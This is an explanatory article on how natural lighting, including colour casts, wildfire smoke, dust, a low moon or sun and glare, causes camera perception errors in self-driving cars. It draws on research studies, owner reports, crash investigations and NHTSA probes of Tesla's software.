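Overexposure may explain part of the confusion. Suppose a red lamp has raw red, green and blue values of (1, 0.1, 0.05), which give a hue of 3 degrees. If the exposure is eight times too long, red stays at its maximum of 1 while green rises to 0.8 and blue to 0.4. The hue becomes 40 degrees, so the lamp looks orange in the picture even without coloured light from the sky. This tends to happen at dusk and at night, when the camera exposes for a dark street.

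These figures describe a labelling tool, not the software that drives a car. A trained detector can also use the position of the lit lamp in its housing, the shape of the signal and the previous frames. But amber and red lie close together on the colour circle, and coloured light and exposure shift both, so any system that relies on colour faces the same trade-off and has to accept some errors in one direction to avoid errors in the other.

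### What a colour cast costs a network

The best-known measurement of white-balance errors, published by Afifi and Brown in 2019, is now dated. They made ten versions of each validation image in ImageNet, the standard collection for testing classifiers, by combining five colour temperatures, from 2,850 K to 7,500 K, with two styles of camera processing. Leaving out 899 greyscale pictures, this produced 491,010 test images. Six well-known classifiers trained on the ordinary ImageNet photographs lost between 10.2 and 11.2 percentage points of accuracy on the altered images. AlexNet, from 2012, lost the most, but the much stronger ResNet-50 lost almost as much (11.1 points), so better accuracy on normal pictures had brought no extra tolerance of colour casts. In one example, a change of colour temperature switched ResNet-50's classification from a bee to rapeseed.

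The team repeated the test on semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a category such as road or sky and is closer to what a car needs. On 20,000 images made from 2,000 originals, the overlap between predicted and true regions fell by 2.3 points for one network and 3.1 for the other. The smaller loss makes some sense, because a road's layout and texture survive a tint, while telling two breeds of cat apart may depend on fur colour. But the two tests used different images, networks and scores, so their results are only loosely comparable.

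The averages may understate the harm. For most pictures, one of the five colour temperatures is close to the correct one, so the average includes images with hardly any cast, and the loss at the worst temperature must be larger. The averages may also overstate the harm, because a program simulated the colour casts. For each picture, it found images with a similar range of colours in a library of 1,797 photographs and applied a blend of the changes that a wrong camera setting had made to them. Some of the lost accuracy could come from flaws in the simulation or from the change of processing style.

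The elaborate method was necessary because the usual shortcut, training networks on colour jitter, doesn't reproduce real white-balance errors. Jitter randomly shifts the hue or multiplies the channels of a finished picture. A real white-balance error occurs earlier, while the values are still raw. The camera then applies a tone curve, adjusts hue and saturation, and clips whatever is too bright, so the final cast differs between shadows and highlights and from one colour to another. No single multiplication of the finished picture reproduces that. Jitter also creates colours that no illuminant would produce, such as the green skin and purple grass that Afifi and Brown mention. A network trained on such colours can still perform poorly on a street lit at 2,850 K. Training on realistic casts works better, though it has some drawbacks.

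This experiment doesn't seem to have been repeated on current classifiers, so the 10-point figure shouldn't be applied to a car on the road today. In the closest newer test, *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. It recoloured all or part of each of 493 photographs in nine ways and asked questions whose answers didn't depend on colour. A model passed on a photograph only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine variants. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, passed on 38.7% of the photographs, while InternVL2.5 with 26 billion passed on 83.0%. Within most model families, larger models did better. But each recolouring shifted the hue by at least 90 degrees, enough to turn a red car yellow-green, whereas the sunset correction shifted the amber lamp's hue by 20. The models are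 also old by the standards of late 2026, and a model could fail because it was bad at the questions, regardless of colour.

In *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?*, Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2024) altered the colour of the illumination, the brightness and the contrast in photographs of German streets. They then compared how well two versions of a small network segmented the images. One version had layers that divide each response by the activity around it, a calculation neuroscientists use to describe how visual neurons adapt. It segmented the altered streets better and more consistently than the other, with only 1.8% more parameters. This suggests that colour tolerance depends partly on a network's design, not just its training pictures. The result can't be used to estimate how much worse a carmaker's network would perform under an orange sky.

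### San Francisco, 9 September 2020

On a Wednesday in September 2020, wildfire smoke created a natural test of coloured light in a city with self-driving cars. Strong winds had pushed smoke from fires in the Sierra Nevada foothills, Oregon and Washington State over the Bay Area, where it filtered the blue out of the daylight. Much of the smoke was probably high overhead. VentureBeat reported that ground-level monitors generally showed healthy or moderate air quality, apart from unhealthy air over Oakland and San Francisco in the morning.

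The day was also dark. The sun was still invisible at mid-morning, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Photographs Capture Eerie Skies That Cloaked the Bay Area*, and drivers kept their headlights on all day. Mother Jones (2020) reported that street lights stayed on too and that some residents overslept. A photograph in UPI's *Orange Skies Blanket San Francisco* (2020), taken at 11:30 a.m., shows a line of headlights coming off the Bay Bridge while fog and smoke obscure downtown.

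Smoke-filtered daylight, white headlights and street lamps lit different parts of the same frame, and a single set of colour gains can suit only one of them. The dim light also required longer exposures, which make signals and brake lights more likely to saturate. The colour itself may have been less harmful than it looked. Suppose the smoke left light with relative strengths of 1 in red, 0.3 in green and 0.02 in blue. A white lane line that reflects 80% of each colour gives (0.8, 0.24, 0.016), and a yellow line that reflects 80% of the red, 48% of the green and 24% of the blue gives (0.8, 0.144, 0.005). The blue channel is close to useless, since both values may vanish in the noise. The green values still differ by a factor of 1.67, so software could tell the lines apart if it can handle such an unusual colour balance.

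Test cars were operating in the city that week. For *Waymo and Cruise safety drivers face a bleak choice*, an investigation for The Verge, Hawkins (2020) interviewed seven current and former backup drivers, who sit in test cars and take over when something goes wrong. One, identified as Leo, described stepping out under the orange sky to start his day for Waymo. "The sky looked like Tang," he said, referring to the powdered orange drink, and crews were still setting up cars covered in ash.

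The next day, 10 September, Waymo's contractor told Leo and dozens of others by email that it expected them at work. It moved the drivers due in Twin Peaks to the Richmond district, where it thought the air was better, and at 6:30 pm supervisors told crews to cut their shifts short. Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, grounded its fleet for five days starting the same day. The complaints Hawkins reports were about breathing the smoke and sharing a closed car during the pandemic. The article does not mention any car misreading a road, a signal or the sky.

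No perception failure from sky colour alone is on record for those days, but this is weak evidence that the cars coped. An engineer would not report a misread lane line in a story about working conditions, and a backup driver could have corrected an error without the public hearing about it. Waymo's cars also had lidar and radar, neither of which depends on the colour of daylight, so a camera-only car would have been a better test. New York's orange-brown sky of June 2023 is an obvious place to look for such a case, but a convincing one would need the car's own footage and a comparison with the same streets on a clear day. Ash on the lens is a further complication, because it can block a camera's view under any sky.

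### Dust

Airborne dust also tints camera images. *Fast Dust Sand Image Enhancement Based on Color Correction* (2023) attributes the yellowish or reddish look of sandstorm images to particles that scatter and absorb part of the spectrum, and reports that methods designed for haze fail on them. Unlike smoke high overhead, dust on a road also hangs between the camera and the objects it needs to detect, so it is hard to tell whether the colour caused a detection failure.

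A farm experiment in Bavaria comes close to separating the two. In *RB-Dust*, Buckel, Oksanen and Dietmueller (2023) fixed a camera to a boom and drove a tractor with a disc harrow underneath it to photograph the same scene with and without dust. They set the white balance by hand, which rules out a bad automatic correction as a cause of errors. They then tested whether a standard detector could find a person standing 10, 20 or 30 metres away while the dust blew past. The scores below are average precision, which combines missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1.

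| Distance | Light dust | Medium dust | Heavy dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 20 m | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 30 m | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

Each score rests on only five images, which is why the detector apparently did better at 30 metres than at 20 in light dust. The collapse in heavy dust is too large for the small sample to explain. But the team defined heavy dust as opaque dust that covered the person almost completely, so an attentive driver might also have missed the person, and many of those images wouldn't count as natural adversarial scenes. Medium dust is more informative because it includes people who were fully covered by dust but still visible. From light to medium dust, the score fell by about a third at 30 metres and barely changed at 10.

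*Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) reports similar results from vehicle tests. A pickup truck raised dust in front of the cameras on an off-road track, and segmentation got steadily worse as dusty frames replaced clear ones from the same place. Versions of the network that kept a finer grid of image features degraded less.

A comparison with fog suggests that the tint is not the main problem. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) ran an unmodified detector on real traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and blowing sand. They used one confidence threshold (the lowest score at which the detector reports an object) for all four conditions, aiming to miss no more than 20% of the objects. The detector exceeded that limit in fog, missing 25%, and they report no such failure in sand. Fog is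 nearly colourless, but it reduces the contrast between an object and its background, which white-balance gains cannot restore.

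## False detections: the moon taken for a traffic light

In July 2021 Tesla owner Jordan Nelson posted a video of his car's centre screen as he drove along a highway in North Carolina. A yellow moon is low in the sky ahead of the car, and the screen keeps showing yellow traffic lights that aren't on the road. Udayavani's *Tesla’s Autopilot feature mistakes moon for yellow traffic light* (2021) describes how a light appears on the display, comes closer and passes, and then another appears.

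NDTV's *Tesla Autopilot Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* (2021) reports the account Nelson gave to ViralHog, a company that licenses viral videos. He had just subscribed to Full Self-Driving and had gone to a four-lane highway to try it. The car was "hesitating a little bit" where it would normally hold its set speed, and when he looked up he saw a nearly full moon directly ahead. He thought haze from wildfires in the western states had made it yellower than usual. That is plausible, though a low moon looks yellow through clean air too.

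The video doesn't settle whether the car slowed down. Nelson posted that it "wanted to keep slowing down", and NDTV says the footage shows the car slowing. Robitzki's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Moon for Yellow Traffic Light* says the car held a steady 64 miles per hour through every phantom light. According to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*, Nelson said when asked that he had felt a slight hesitation, not a firm slowdown. A hesitation that small might not change a speed display that shows whole numbers. He may also have pressed the accelerator, which the video wouldn't show. The AI Incident Database records the slowing as alleged.

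The clip also doesn't show the software version, the image from the car's camera or the detector's scores, so even the moon's role is an inference. The inference is strong because the moon was the obvious yellow light ahead and a second owner replied with a video of the same thing. Tesla and Elon Musk had not responded when SlashGear and Input wrote about the clip, and neither seems to have explained it publicly since.

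### Suns, billboards and a broken sign

Owners had reported the same error with the sun a year earlier. In *AP sees the sun as a Red traffic light at dusk*, a thread on the Tesla Motors Club forum, a driver described travelling at 65 miles per hour on a freeway, facing a small sun reddened by smoke from Californian fires. The car displayed a red light several times and slowed gradually, as it would for a junction. He described the slowing more clearly than Nelson did, but posted a photograph, not a video.

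Another owner in the thread was waiting at a junction in Seattle when the sun appeared on his screen as a third traffic light, flipping between yellow and red. The false light vanished once he drove off. In *Tesla Autopilot/FSD Quirk*, a third owner describes an endless chain of yellow lights under a hazy morning sun. He was using only cruise control, and the car drove normally, so a phantom light can appear on the screen without affecting the driving.

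Low sun can also make a real lamp look lit when it is off. Guerin, testing version 10.69.2.2 of the software, reported that unlit yellow school lights confused it when the sun brightened them. At a traffic light in the same conditions, the display showed bright green and the car failed to slow for a yellow, so he took over. He noted that the sun lines up with that road for only a few minutes on a few days a year.

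There seems to be no well-documented public case of a car mistaking the sun or moon for a traffic light in 2025 or 2026. The nearest is a complaint to NHTSA (2025) about a Model 3 on a bridge in Massachusetts that January, with the sun low behind it. The car slowed by about 10 miles per hour in under a second before the owner overrode it, and he suspected that a girder's shadow was the cause. InsideEVs' *'All This Just For a Waymo To Drive Better'* relays an owner's report that the software misread a real yellow light in direct sun glare.

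The lack of recent cases may mean that newer software handles the moon better, or that owners no longer think a phantom light is worth posting. Forum clips can't show how often the error occurs per mile, and controlled tests of signal detectors, such as TigAug's, rely on altered photographs.

Signs and cargo have caused similar mistakes, although these are not natural adversarial scenes. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) lists a truck carrying traffic lights, a billboard with a picture of a stop sign, and a roadside Burger King sign. The billboard made one car stop completely at the same spot every time. Business Insider reports that the car that misread the Burger King sign began to slow on a 40-mph road and then carried on, while OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2020) reports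 that it stopped. Tesla fixed that error in a later update.

The problem affects more than one manufacturer. The Autopian describes a Li L9, a Chinese SUV, that slowed sharply on an expressway as it passed under a billboard advertising vans. In the Shanghai news report *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (上观新闻, 2025), a professional test driver recalls a warning sign that had lost most of the character for "slow", leaving a ring of flashing red lights. The driving system took it for a red light and braked hard at 90 km/h. He had seen the sign coming and already had his foot on the accelerator.

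### Why a single frame is ambiguous

The moon is about 3,500 kilometres wide and a signal lamp is 20 or 30 centimetres wide, but a camera records only the angle each one spans. For an object that looks small, that angle in radians is its width divided by its distance. The moon spans about 0.52 degrees, the same as a 30 cm lamp at 33 metres or a 20 cm lamp at 22 metres. The sun looks almost the same width as the moon, and the freeway driver estimated by eye that it matched a signal about 100 feet (30 metres) away.

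The moon's width in pixels depends on the camera. In *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars*, Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues (2019) used a camera with a 66-degree field of view and an image 1,280 pixels wide. Near the centre of that image, the scale is about 985 pixels per radian, so the moon appears as a disc about 9 pixels across. At that size, its grey patches mostly disappear.

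A low moon can also match a traffic light's height in the frame, whereas a high moon appears where no signal would be. If a lamp hangs 5 metres above the road and the camera is mounted at 1.3 metres, the lamp is 6.4 degrees above the horizon when seen from 33 metres away. A moon that low is also yellowish, so it can match the lamp in colour, size and height at once.

A person would look for the signal's dark housing, its two unlit lamps, and the pole or wire that holds it up. At dusk, though, a dark housing may be almost invisible in the image against a dark sky. A detector trained on many such images may learn to accept a bright amber disc without a visible housing as a signal, because many real signals look like that at night.

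### What changes as the car moves

A car's motion toward a traffic light distinguishes the lamp from the moon within about a second. At 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), the car goes from 66 metres away to 33 metres away in 1.1 seconds, and the lamp doubles in apparent size. The moon is so far away that its apparent size doesn't change. The table uses the same camera and lamp, with the moon 6.4 degrees above the horizon, and gives all sizes and heights in pixels.

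| Time | Distance to lamp | Lamp width | Lamp height above horizon | Moon width | Moon height above horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 66 m | 4.5 | 55 | 9 | 110 |
| 1.1 s | 33 m | 9 | 110 | 9 | 110 |
| 1.65 s | 16.5 m | 18 | 221 | 9 | 110 |

The lamp's rise in the frame is easier to measure than its growth, because in the first 1.1 seconds it climbs by 55 pixels and widens by less than 5. But the software has to allow for the car's pitching, since a one-degree tilt moves everything in the frame by about 17 pixels.

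Unlike the moon, a lamp grows in the image as the car approaches, but too little to show between neighbouring frames. At 36 frames a second, the car advances 0.83 metres per frame, so the image of a lamp 66 metres away grows by about 1.3%, or 0.06 of a pixel. Software that processes each frame separately, or compares only two or three in a row, gets practically the same image from the lamp and the moon. To tell them apart, it needs to follow the disc over dozens of frames and check whether the changes fit an object at a fixed place on the road.

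Nelson's chain of lights may have appeared because the software estimated distance from apparent size. *aUToLights* (Wu, Amenta and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system for the University of Toronto's self-driving car. When the detector finds a light that isn't on the map, the software assumes the light has the standard physical size and calculates its distance. It stores the light as a fixed object in the world once the light has appeared in two consecutive frames.

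Applied to the moon, such a method would go wrong in a particular way:

1. The disc is 9 pixels wide, so the software places a 30 cm lamp 33 metres ahead.
2. The car drives towards that position, and the stored lamp gets closer on the display.
3. The moon is still 9 pixels wide, so each new frame implies a lamp 33 metres ahead of where the car is now.
4. Once the new position is too far from the stored one to be the same lamp, the software creates a second lamp.
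5. The car passes the first lamp, and the process repeats.

At 64 miles per hour the car would reach each phantom lamp after about 1.2 seconds, which fits Udayavani's description of lights that approach, pass and are replaced by new ones. This explanation is still an inference, because Tesla hasn't published how its 2021 software placed traffic lights. Recombu's *A self-driving Tesla mistook the moon for a traffic light* suggests a simpler cause, saying that the icon flashes up whenever the moon comes into full view. If trees or other vehicles kept hiding the moon, the software could have repeatedly lost and redetected it.

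The same inference might explain the steady 64 miles per hour. Even braking hard at 6 metres per second squared, a car at that speed needs about 68 metres to stop. It can't stop for a yellow light 33 metres ahead, so the sensible response is to drive through. A red light calls for braking however late it appears, which would fit the freeway driver's account of slowing for a red sun.

In the Seattle case, the extra light vanished when the car moved. The owner guessed that the software had taken the sun for a signal because it had real ones on either side. That seems more likely than that Tesla's software checked motion, since the freeway driver saw his phantom light while traveling at 65 miles per hour.

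### Checking against a map

A car with a map of traffic lights can ignore lights that appear anywhere else. This approach dates back at least to *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (2011), by Fairfield and Urmson at Google. They mapped the three-dimensional positions of more than 4,000 traffic lights and the movements each one controls. They used the map to predict where the lights would appear in the camera image, but still needed the camera to identify their colour.

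The mapping would tend to exclude the moon. Possatti and colleagues explain that Fairfield and Urmson located each lamp by triangulation, which finds the point where lines of sight from several positions of the car come closest to meeting. Lines of sight to the moon are effectively parallel, so they give no position on the road.

Possatti and colleagues built a later version for a research car in Vitória, Brazil. When the car comes within 100 metres of a mapped signal, the software calculates where the signal should appear in the image and draws a circle around that point. The circle's radius corresponds to 1.5 metres at the lamp. The software discards every detection whose centre falls outside all the circles, then takes the signal's colour from the remaining detection closest to a mapped lamp. On a highway with no mapped signals nearby, the car doesn't run the detector, so the moon can't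 cause a false detection.

The protection is weaker near a real signal. With their camera, the circle's radius is about 15 pixels when the lamp is 100 metres away and 45 pixels at 33 metres, so a moon 9 pixels wide can fit inside it. The real lamp will usually be closer to the centre and override the moon, but if the detector misses the lamp, the system could read the signal's colour from the moon. Barnes, Maddern and Posner (2015) address a related weakness by accounting for uncertainty in the map and the car's position, which limits where the detector searches and what size of light it looks for.

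*Robocars driving when the map is wrong* points out that maps go out of date, usually because of construction. In the Vitória design, a newly installed signal has no circle, so the car ignores it and may run a red light. A removed signal still has a circle but no lamp in it, so the software treats the signal as switched off, and the car slows and, if necessary, stops at an empty junction.

Wu and colleagues designed their system to tolerate both errors. A mapped signal with no matching detection has no effect, and an unmapped detection can become a new signal after two frames. The second rule lets the car obey a new traffic light, but it also lets the car mistake the moon for one. They assume that false detections are scattered and unlikely to recur in the same place, but the moon stays in the same part of the image for as long as the car faces it. A stricter rule could accept an unmapped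 light only after its motion in the image fits a fixed position on the road, but the car would then respond later to a real one.

Tesla's cars have some map data, but it can't override what the cameras detect. Tesla's manual page *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* explains that even the newest maps don't include every signal, so the feature relies heavily on the cameras. It also warns that the feature may detect a light wrongly and slow the car unexpectedly. Relying on cameras lets the feature work on roads that nobody has mapped in detail, but it also makes these errors possible.

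### Needless braking or a missed red light

Designers have to choose how much evidence the car needs before it responds to a possible signal. Let p be the probability that the signal is real and requires a stop, F the cost of braking for nothing, and M the cost of driving through a real red light. Braking is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If running a red light is 100 times as bad as slowing down needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability that a light is a real red signal is above about 1%. Near that threshold, about 99 out of 100 slowdowns would be unnecessary. A well-designed system can therefore have a high rate of false detections by choice, at least where real signals are common.

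Location changes p a great deal. Suppose that a bright amber disc is 1,000 times as likely to appear when a signal is ahead as when there is none. At a known junction, where the odds of a signal were already even, the disc makes a signal almost certain. On a rural highway where the odds were 1 to 100,000, they rise only to 1 to 100, which is at the threshold. A car with no reliable map has more trouble telling these situations apart, so it has to accept more phantom lights or miss more real ones.

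In October 2025 the regulator NHTSA opened an investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covering about 2.9 million Teslas. TribLive reported that the agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of them, a car drove into a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. In a follow-up letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA said it would assess how accurately the software detects traffic signals. The investigation was still open in March 2026, according to Electrek. The reports don't establish that lighting caused any of these crashes, or that the software missed the signals rather than detecting them and responding wrongly.

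Needless braking is usually less dangerous, but the danger depends on how hard the car brakes and who is behind it. If two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and the first brakes to a full stop, a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard needs a gap of at least 45 metres to avoid a collision. Many drivers leave less. A slight hesitation like the one Nelson described hardly changes the gap. Drivers who get frequent false alarms also learn to press the accelerator without looking, which overrides the braking even when the light is real.

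Possatti's team and Tesla both favour stopping. Possatti's team had too few pictures of yellow lights to train on, so they merged yellow with red because they thought it better for the car to stop at a yellow light than to drive through. When Tesla launched its traffic light feature in 2020, the car would slow for every light it detected, including green lights and ones that were off, and would continue only after the driver confirmed, according to release notes reproduced by InsideEVs. Under that rule, a car that misreads red as green still slows down, but a falsely detected light of any colour can also slow it.

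A gentler first response makes both errors less harmful. The car can slow gently for about a second while it tracks the light through 30 or 40 more frames. In that time a real lamp will grow and rise in the image, unlike the moon. This works only if the detector finds the light early, because at highway speed the car can't stop in time for a lamp that already looks as large as the moon.

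## Missed detections: glare and bright skies

A car's cameras can miss a truck or a person in plain view if the light leaves too little difference between the object and whatever is behind it. The usual measure of that difference is contrast:

C = (L(object) − L) / L

L is luminance, the brightness of a surface from the viewer's position, in candela per square metre (cd/m²). An object darker than its background has negative contrast, and at zero contrast, only colour can distinguish them. The early layers of a detection network respond largely to differences between neighbouring pixels. As contrast approaches zero, those responses weaken until the object's score falls below the reporting threshold and the detector misses it.

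### How light removes contrast

Suppose the shaded side of a white trailer stands against a bright sky. The table shows the luminance, in cd/m², that the camera receives or records in three situations.

| Situation | Trailer | Sky | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 8,000 | 10,000 | −0.20 |
| Sensor that saturates at 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Veiling glare of 30,000 | 38,000 | 40,000 | −0.05 |

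Even in the clear view, the contrast is low because white paint and bright sky are similarly bright. A slightly brighter trailer, at 9,800, would have a contrast of only −0.02, even with a perfect camera and no sun in the frame. Dark objects against dark backgrounds also have low contrast. Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı* reports that Musk has described small, dark animals on grey asphalt as hard for Tesla's cameras to detect at night.

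In the saturated case, the sensor doesn't record the real contrast between the trailer and the sky. The camera uses a long exposure to suit a dark road, so both saturate at 6,000. A shorter exposure would separate them again but darken the road.

Veiling glare is stray light that a bright source spreads over the image. Some of the sun's light reflects back and forth between the surfaces of the lens, and some scatters off dust and film on the windshield. It adds roughly the same amount, G, to an object and to the background right behind it. The difference of 2,000 between trailer and sky survives, but it is now a difference between two much larger numbers:

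C with glare = C × L / (L + G)

The formula implies that glare reduces contrast most where the background is dark. A pedestrian in dark clothes at 500 cd/m², in front of a shaded road at 1,000 cd/m², has a contrast of −0.50, much stronger than the trailer's. When glare adds 30,000 cd/m² to both the pedestrian and the road, the contrast falls to −0.016, about a third of the trailer's remaining contrast.

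A veil of 30,000 cd/m² is realistic close to the sun. For the human eye, the Stiles-Holladay formula estimates the veil as 10 × E / θ², where E is the light reaching the eye in lux and θ is the angle in degrees between the source and the object. If a fairly low sun delivers 50,000 lux, the veil is about 31,000 cd/m² at 4 degrees from the sun, 7,800 at 8 degrees and 2,000 at 16. A camera lens scatters light differently, but its glare also fades as the angle from the source increases. Human drivers can remove most of the veil by blocking the sun with a visor.

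Fog and dust also reduce contrast. In the haze model from the first section, an object seen against the horizon sky keeps a fraction t of its contrast. When t is 0.2, the trailer's contrast goes from −0.20 to −0.04.

### Williston, Florida, 7 May 2016

The best-known missed detection happened on a highway near Williston, Florida, where a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S. Autopilot was keeping the car in its lane and controlling its speed. Neither the car nor the driver, Joshua Brown, braked. The car passed under the trailer and Brown died. Tesla had built Autopilot into 70,000 cars since October 2014, according to Scientific American's *Deadly Tesla Crash Exposes Confusion over Automated Driving*.

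Tesla said in a public statement on 30 June 2016 that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. The company also mentioned the trailer's height and position across the road. It later added that the trailer's radar reflection would have looked much like that of an overhead sign, and that the software ignored such reflections to avoid braking unnecessarily.

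That second explanation matters because the car relied on a radar as well as a forward camera, which used a chip from the supplier Mobileye. NHTSA, which closed its own inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect, reported that automatic braking required the two sensors to agree, and that the camera software classified vehicles by comparing them with a large set of images of vehicle rears. Mobileye said at the time that its system was meant to prevent rear-end collisions and that detection of vehicles crossing the car's path would come in 2018. The camera software was therefore poorly suited to recognizing a trailer from the side in any light.

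The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, concluded in September 2017 that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also blamed the design of Autopilot for letting him disengage from driving for long periods. The car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds out of 37 minutes of Autopilot use, and was travelling at 74 miles per hour in a 65 mph zone. The NTSB did not include bright sky in the probable cause. On the missed detection, it found that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path.

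The sun's position is another reason to doubt that the trailer blended into the sky. At about 4:40 p.m., the sun was some 45 degrees up in the west, behind the eastbound car, so it lit the side of the trailer facing the car and didn't shine into the front camera. A white panel in direct sun can reach 15,000 to 20,000 cd/m², several times as bright as a clear blue sky. For the trailer to blend in, the sky behind it would have needed bright haze or cloud. There may have been some, but nobody has published the camera's image.

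A very similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 also counts against the bright-sky explanation. A Tesla on Autopilot drove under a trailer crossing its path before sunrise, killing the driver. The hardware was newer, so the comparison isn't exact, but if the system failed to detect crossing trailers both with and without a bright sky, the sky can't have been essential. NHTSA estimated that an attentive driver could have seen the Williston truck for at least seven seconds, so that scene meets the human condition for a natural adversarial scene, but it is much less clear that light caused the error.

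### Interstate 17, Arizona, November 2023

Glare is more strongly linked to the death of Johna Story, a 71-year-old woman, in Rimrock, Arizona. According to the state police account relayed by KQED, a collision between two vehicles blocked one lane of Interstate 17 just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023 (NHTSA's papers give the 28th). Two people got out of their Toyota 4Runner to direct traffic around the wreck, and a Tesla Model Y then struck the 4Runner and one of them, Story.

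The sun was about 15 minutes from setting. According to Carscoops, direct sunlight obscured the road in the Tesla's own video. *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, attributes the earlier collision to blinding glare too, and adds that the Tesla was using Full Self-Driving (FSD) and struck Story at high speed. Story's death was the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation.

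The glare had apparently already blinded at least one human driver, so this is one of the hard cases in the definition of a natural adversarial scene. An attentive person driving at full speed might not have seen Story in time, but other drivers did stop. The more important question is why neither the car nor its driver slowed down.

Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver. The case settled by July 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court has ruled on what part glare played.

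### The federal investigation

Tesla reported the Arizona crash to NHTSA under the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. In October 2024 the agency opened a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed Story and another injured someone.

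On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the first stage of the case with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) and opened an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 cars with a companion paper of the same title. The count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death and one injury, and the agency planned to examine six more recent incidents.

The alleged defect was also described differently over time. In 2024 it was a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility, but by 2026 it was a failure of degradation detection, the software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. Tesla had introduced this software in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone.

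NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The car therefore missed an object and also failed to warn in time that it might do so.

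Tesla began developing an update to the degradation software on 28 June 2024, one day after it submitted its report on the Arizona crash and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which could mean an earlier warning and not necessarily an avoided crash. Tesla identified no benefit in the other six. In March NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and said its concern covers the system both as first deployed and as later updated.

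Nine may be an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. In EVwire's *Tesla TSLA Q1 2026 Earnings Call Full Transcript*, Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI software, puts FSD's total at close to 10 billion miles in April 2026. Nine known crashes in that distance is a low rate, but the total includes miles in clear weather and miles in which a human driver corrected the car, so nobody outside Tesla can calculate the rate for driving into low sun.

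### How a car could notice that it sees poorly

Degradation detection needs to answer a practical question, which is whether the car can still detect an obstacle far enough away to deal with it. Let D be the greatest distance at which the cameras reliably detect one. A car at speed v, with a reaction time of r and braking at a, can stop in time only if

D ≥ v × r + v² / (2a)

At 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to take over covers 75 metres before braking. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 75. The car therefore needs to detect a stationary vehicle at least 150 metres away, which is five seconds before impact at that speed. An alert one second before a crash is too late for the driver to take over. If glare cuts the detection distance to 60 metres, the highest safe speed under the same assumptions is about 35 miles per hour, so a car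 that can't restore its view should slow down as well as warn the driver.

The software has no record of the objects it missed, so it has to estimate D indirectly. It can measure how many cells in the image have saturated and how sharp the edges are. It can also check whether the cameras still detect something they should, such as a lane line that was clear a moment ago or a sign on the map. A third option is a classifier trained to recognise fog, glare or dust. Tesla's system seems to include such classifiers, since NHTSA asks about training data and classification thresholds for two components called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker".

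An object detector returns an empty list both when the road is deserted and when glare hides all the traffic on it. Its confidence scores can't distinguish the two cases, because a car that the network never detected has no score. A system that relies on its own detections can therefore mistake a road hidden by glare for an empty one.

Measurements over the whole image can miss a small patch of glare. With a camera like the one in the moon example and a 1,280 by 960 pixel image, a patch 10 degrees across covers about 2% of the frame, and the rest may be crisp. But if the patch is directly ahead, it can hide an entire car more than about 10 metres away. To detect such glare, the software has to give far more weight to the part of the image that shows the road and traffic.

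Classifiers are vulnerable to distribution shift. One trained on fog and glare may not recognize an unfamiliar mixture, such as dust lit from behind by a setting sun. A person labelling the training images by hand may also label a hazy frame as clear because the nearest car is visible, even though a car at 150 metres would not be.

False alarms are the hardest constraint. Suppose the software checks the view once a second and wrongly reports a problem 0.1% of the time. The driver would get a false warning about every 17 minutes and would soon ignore all warnings. Designers can raise the threshold for a warning, but the software then misses more real degradation. They can also make it wait until a problem has lasted several seconds, though at highway speed a car travels 90 metres in three seconds. This delay is especially a problem with glare, which often begins suddenly when a car comes over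 a hill or out of the shade.

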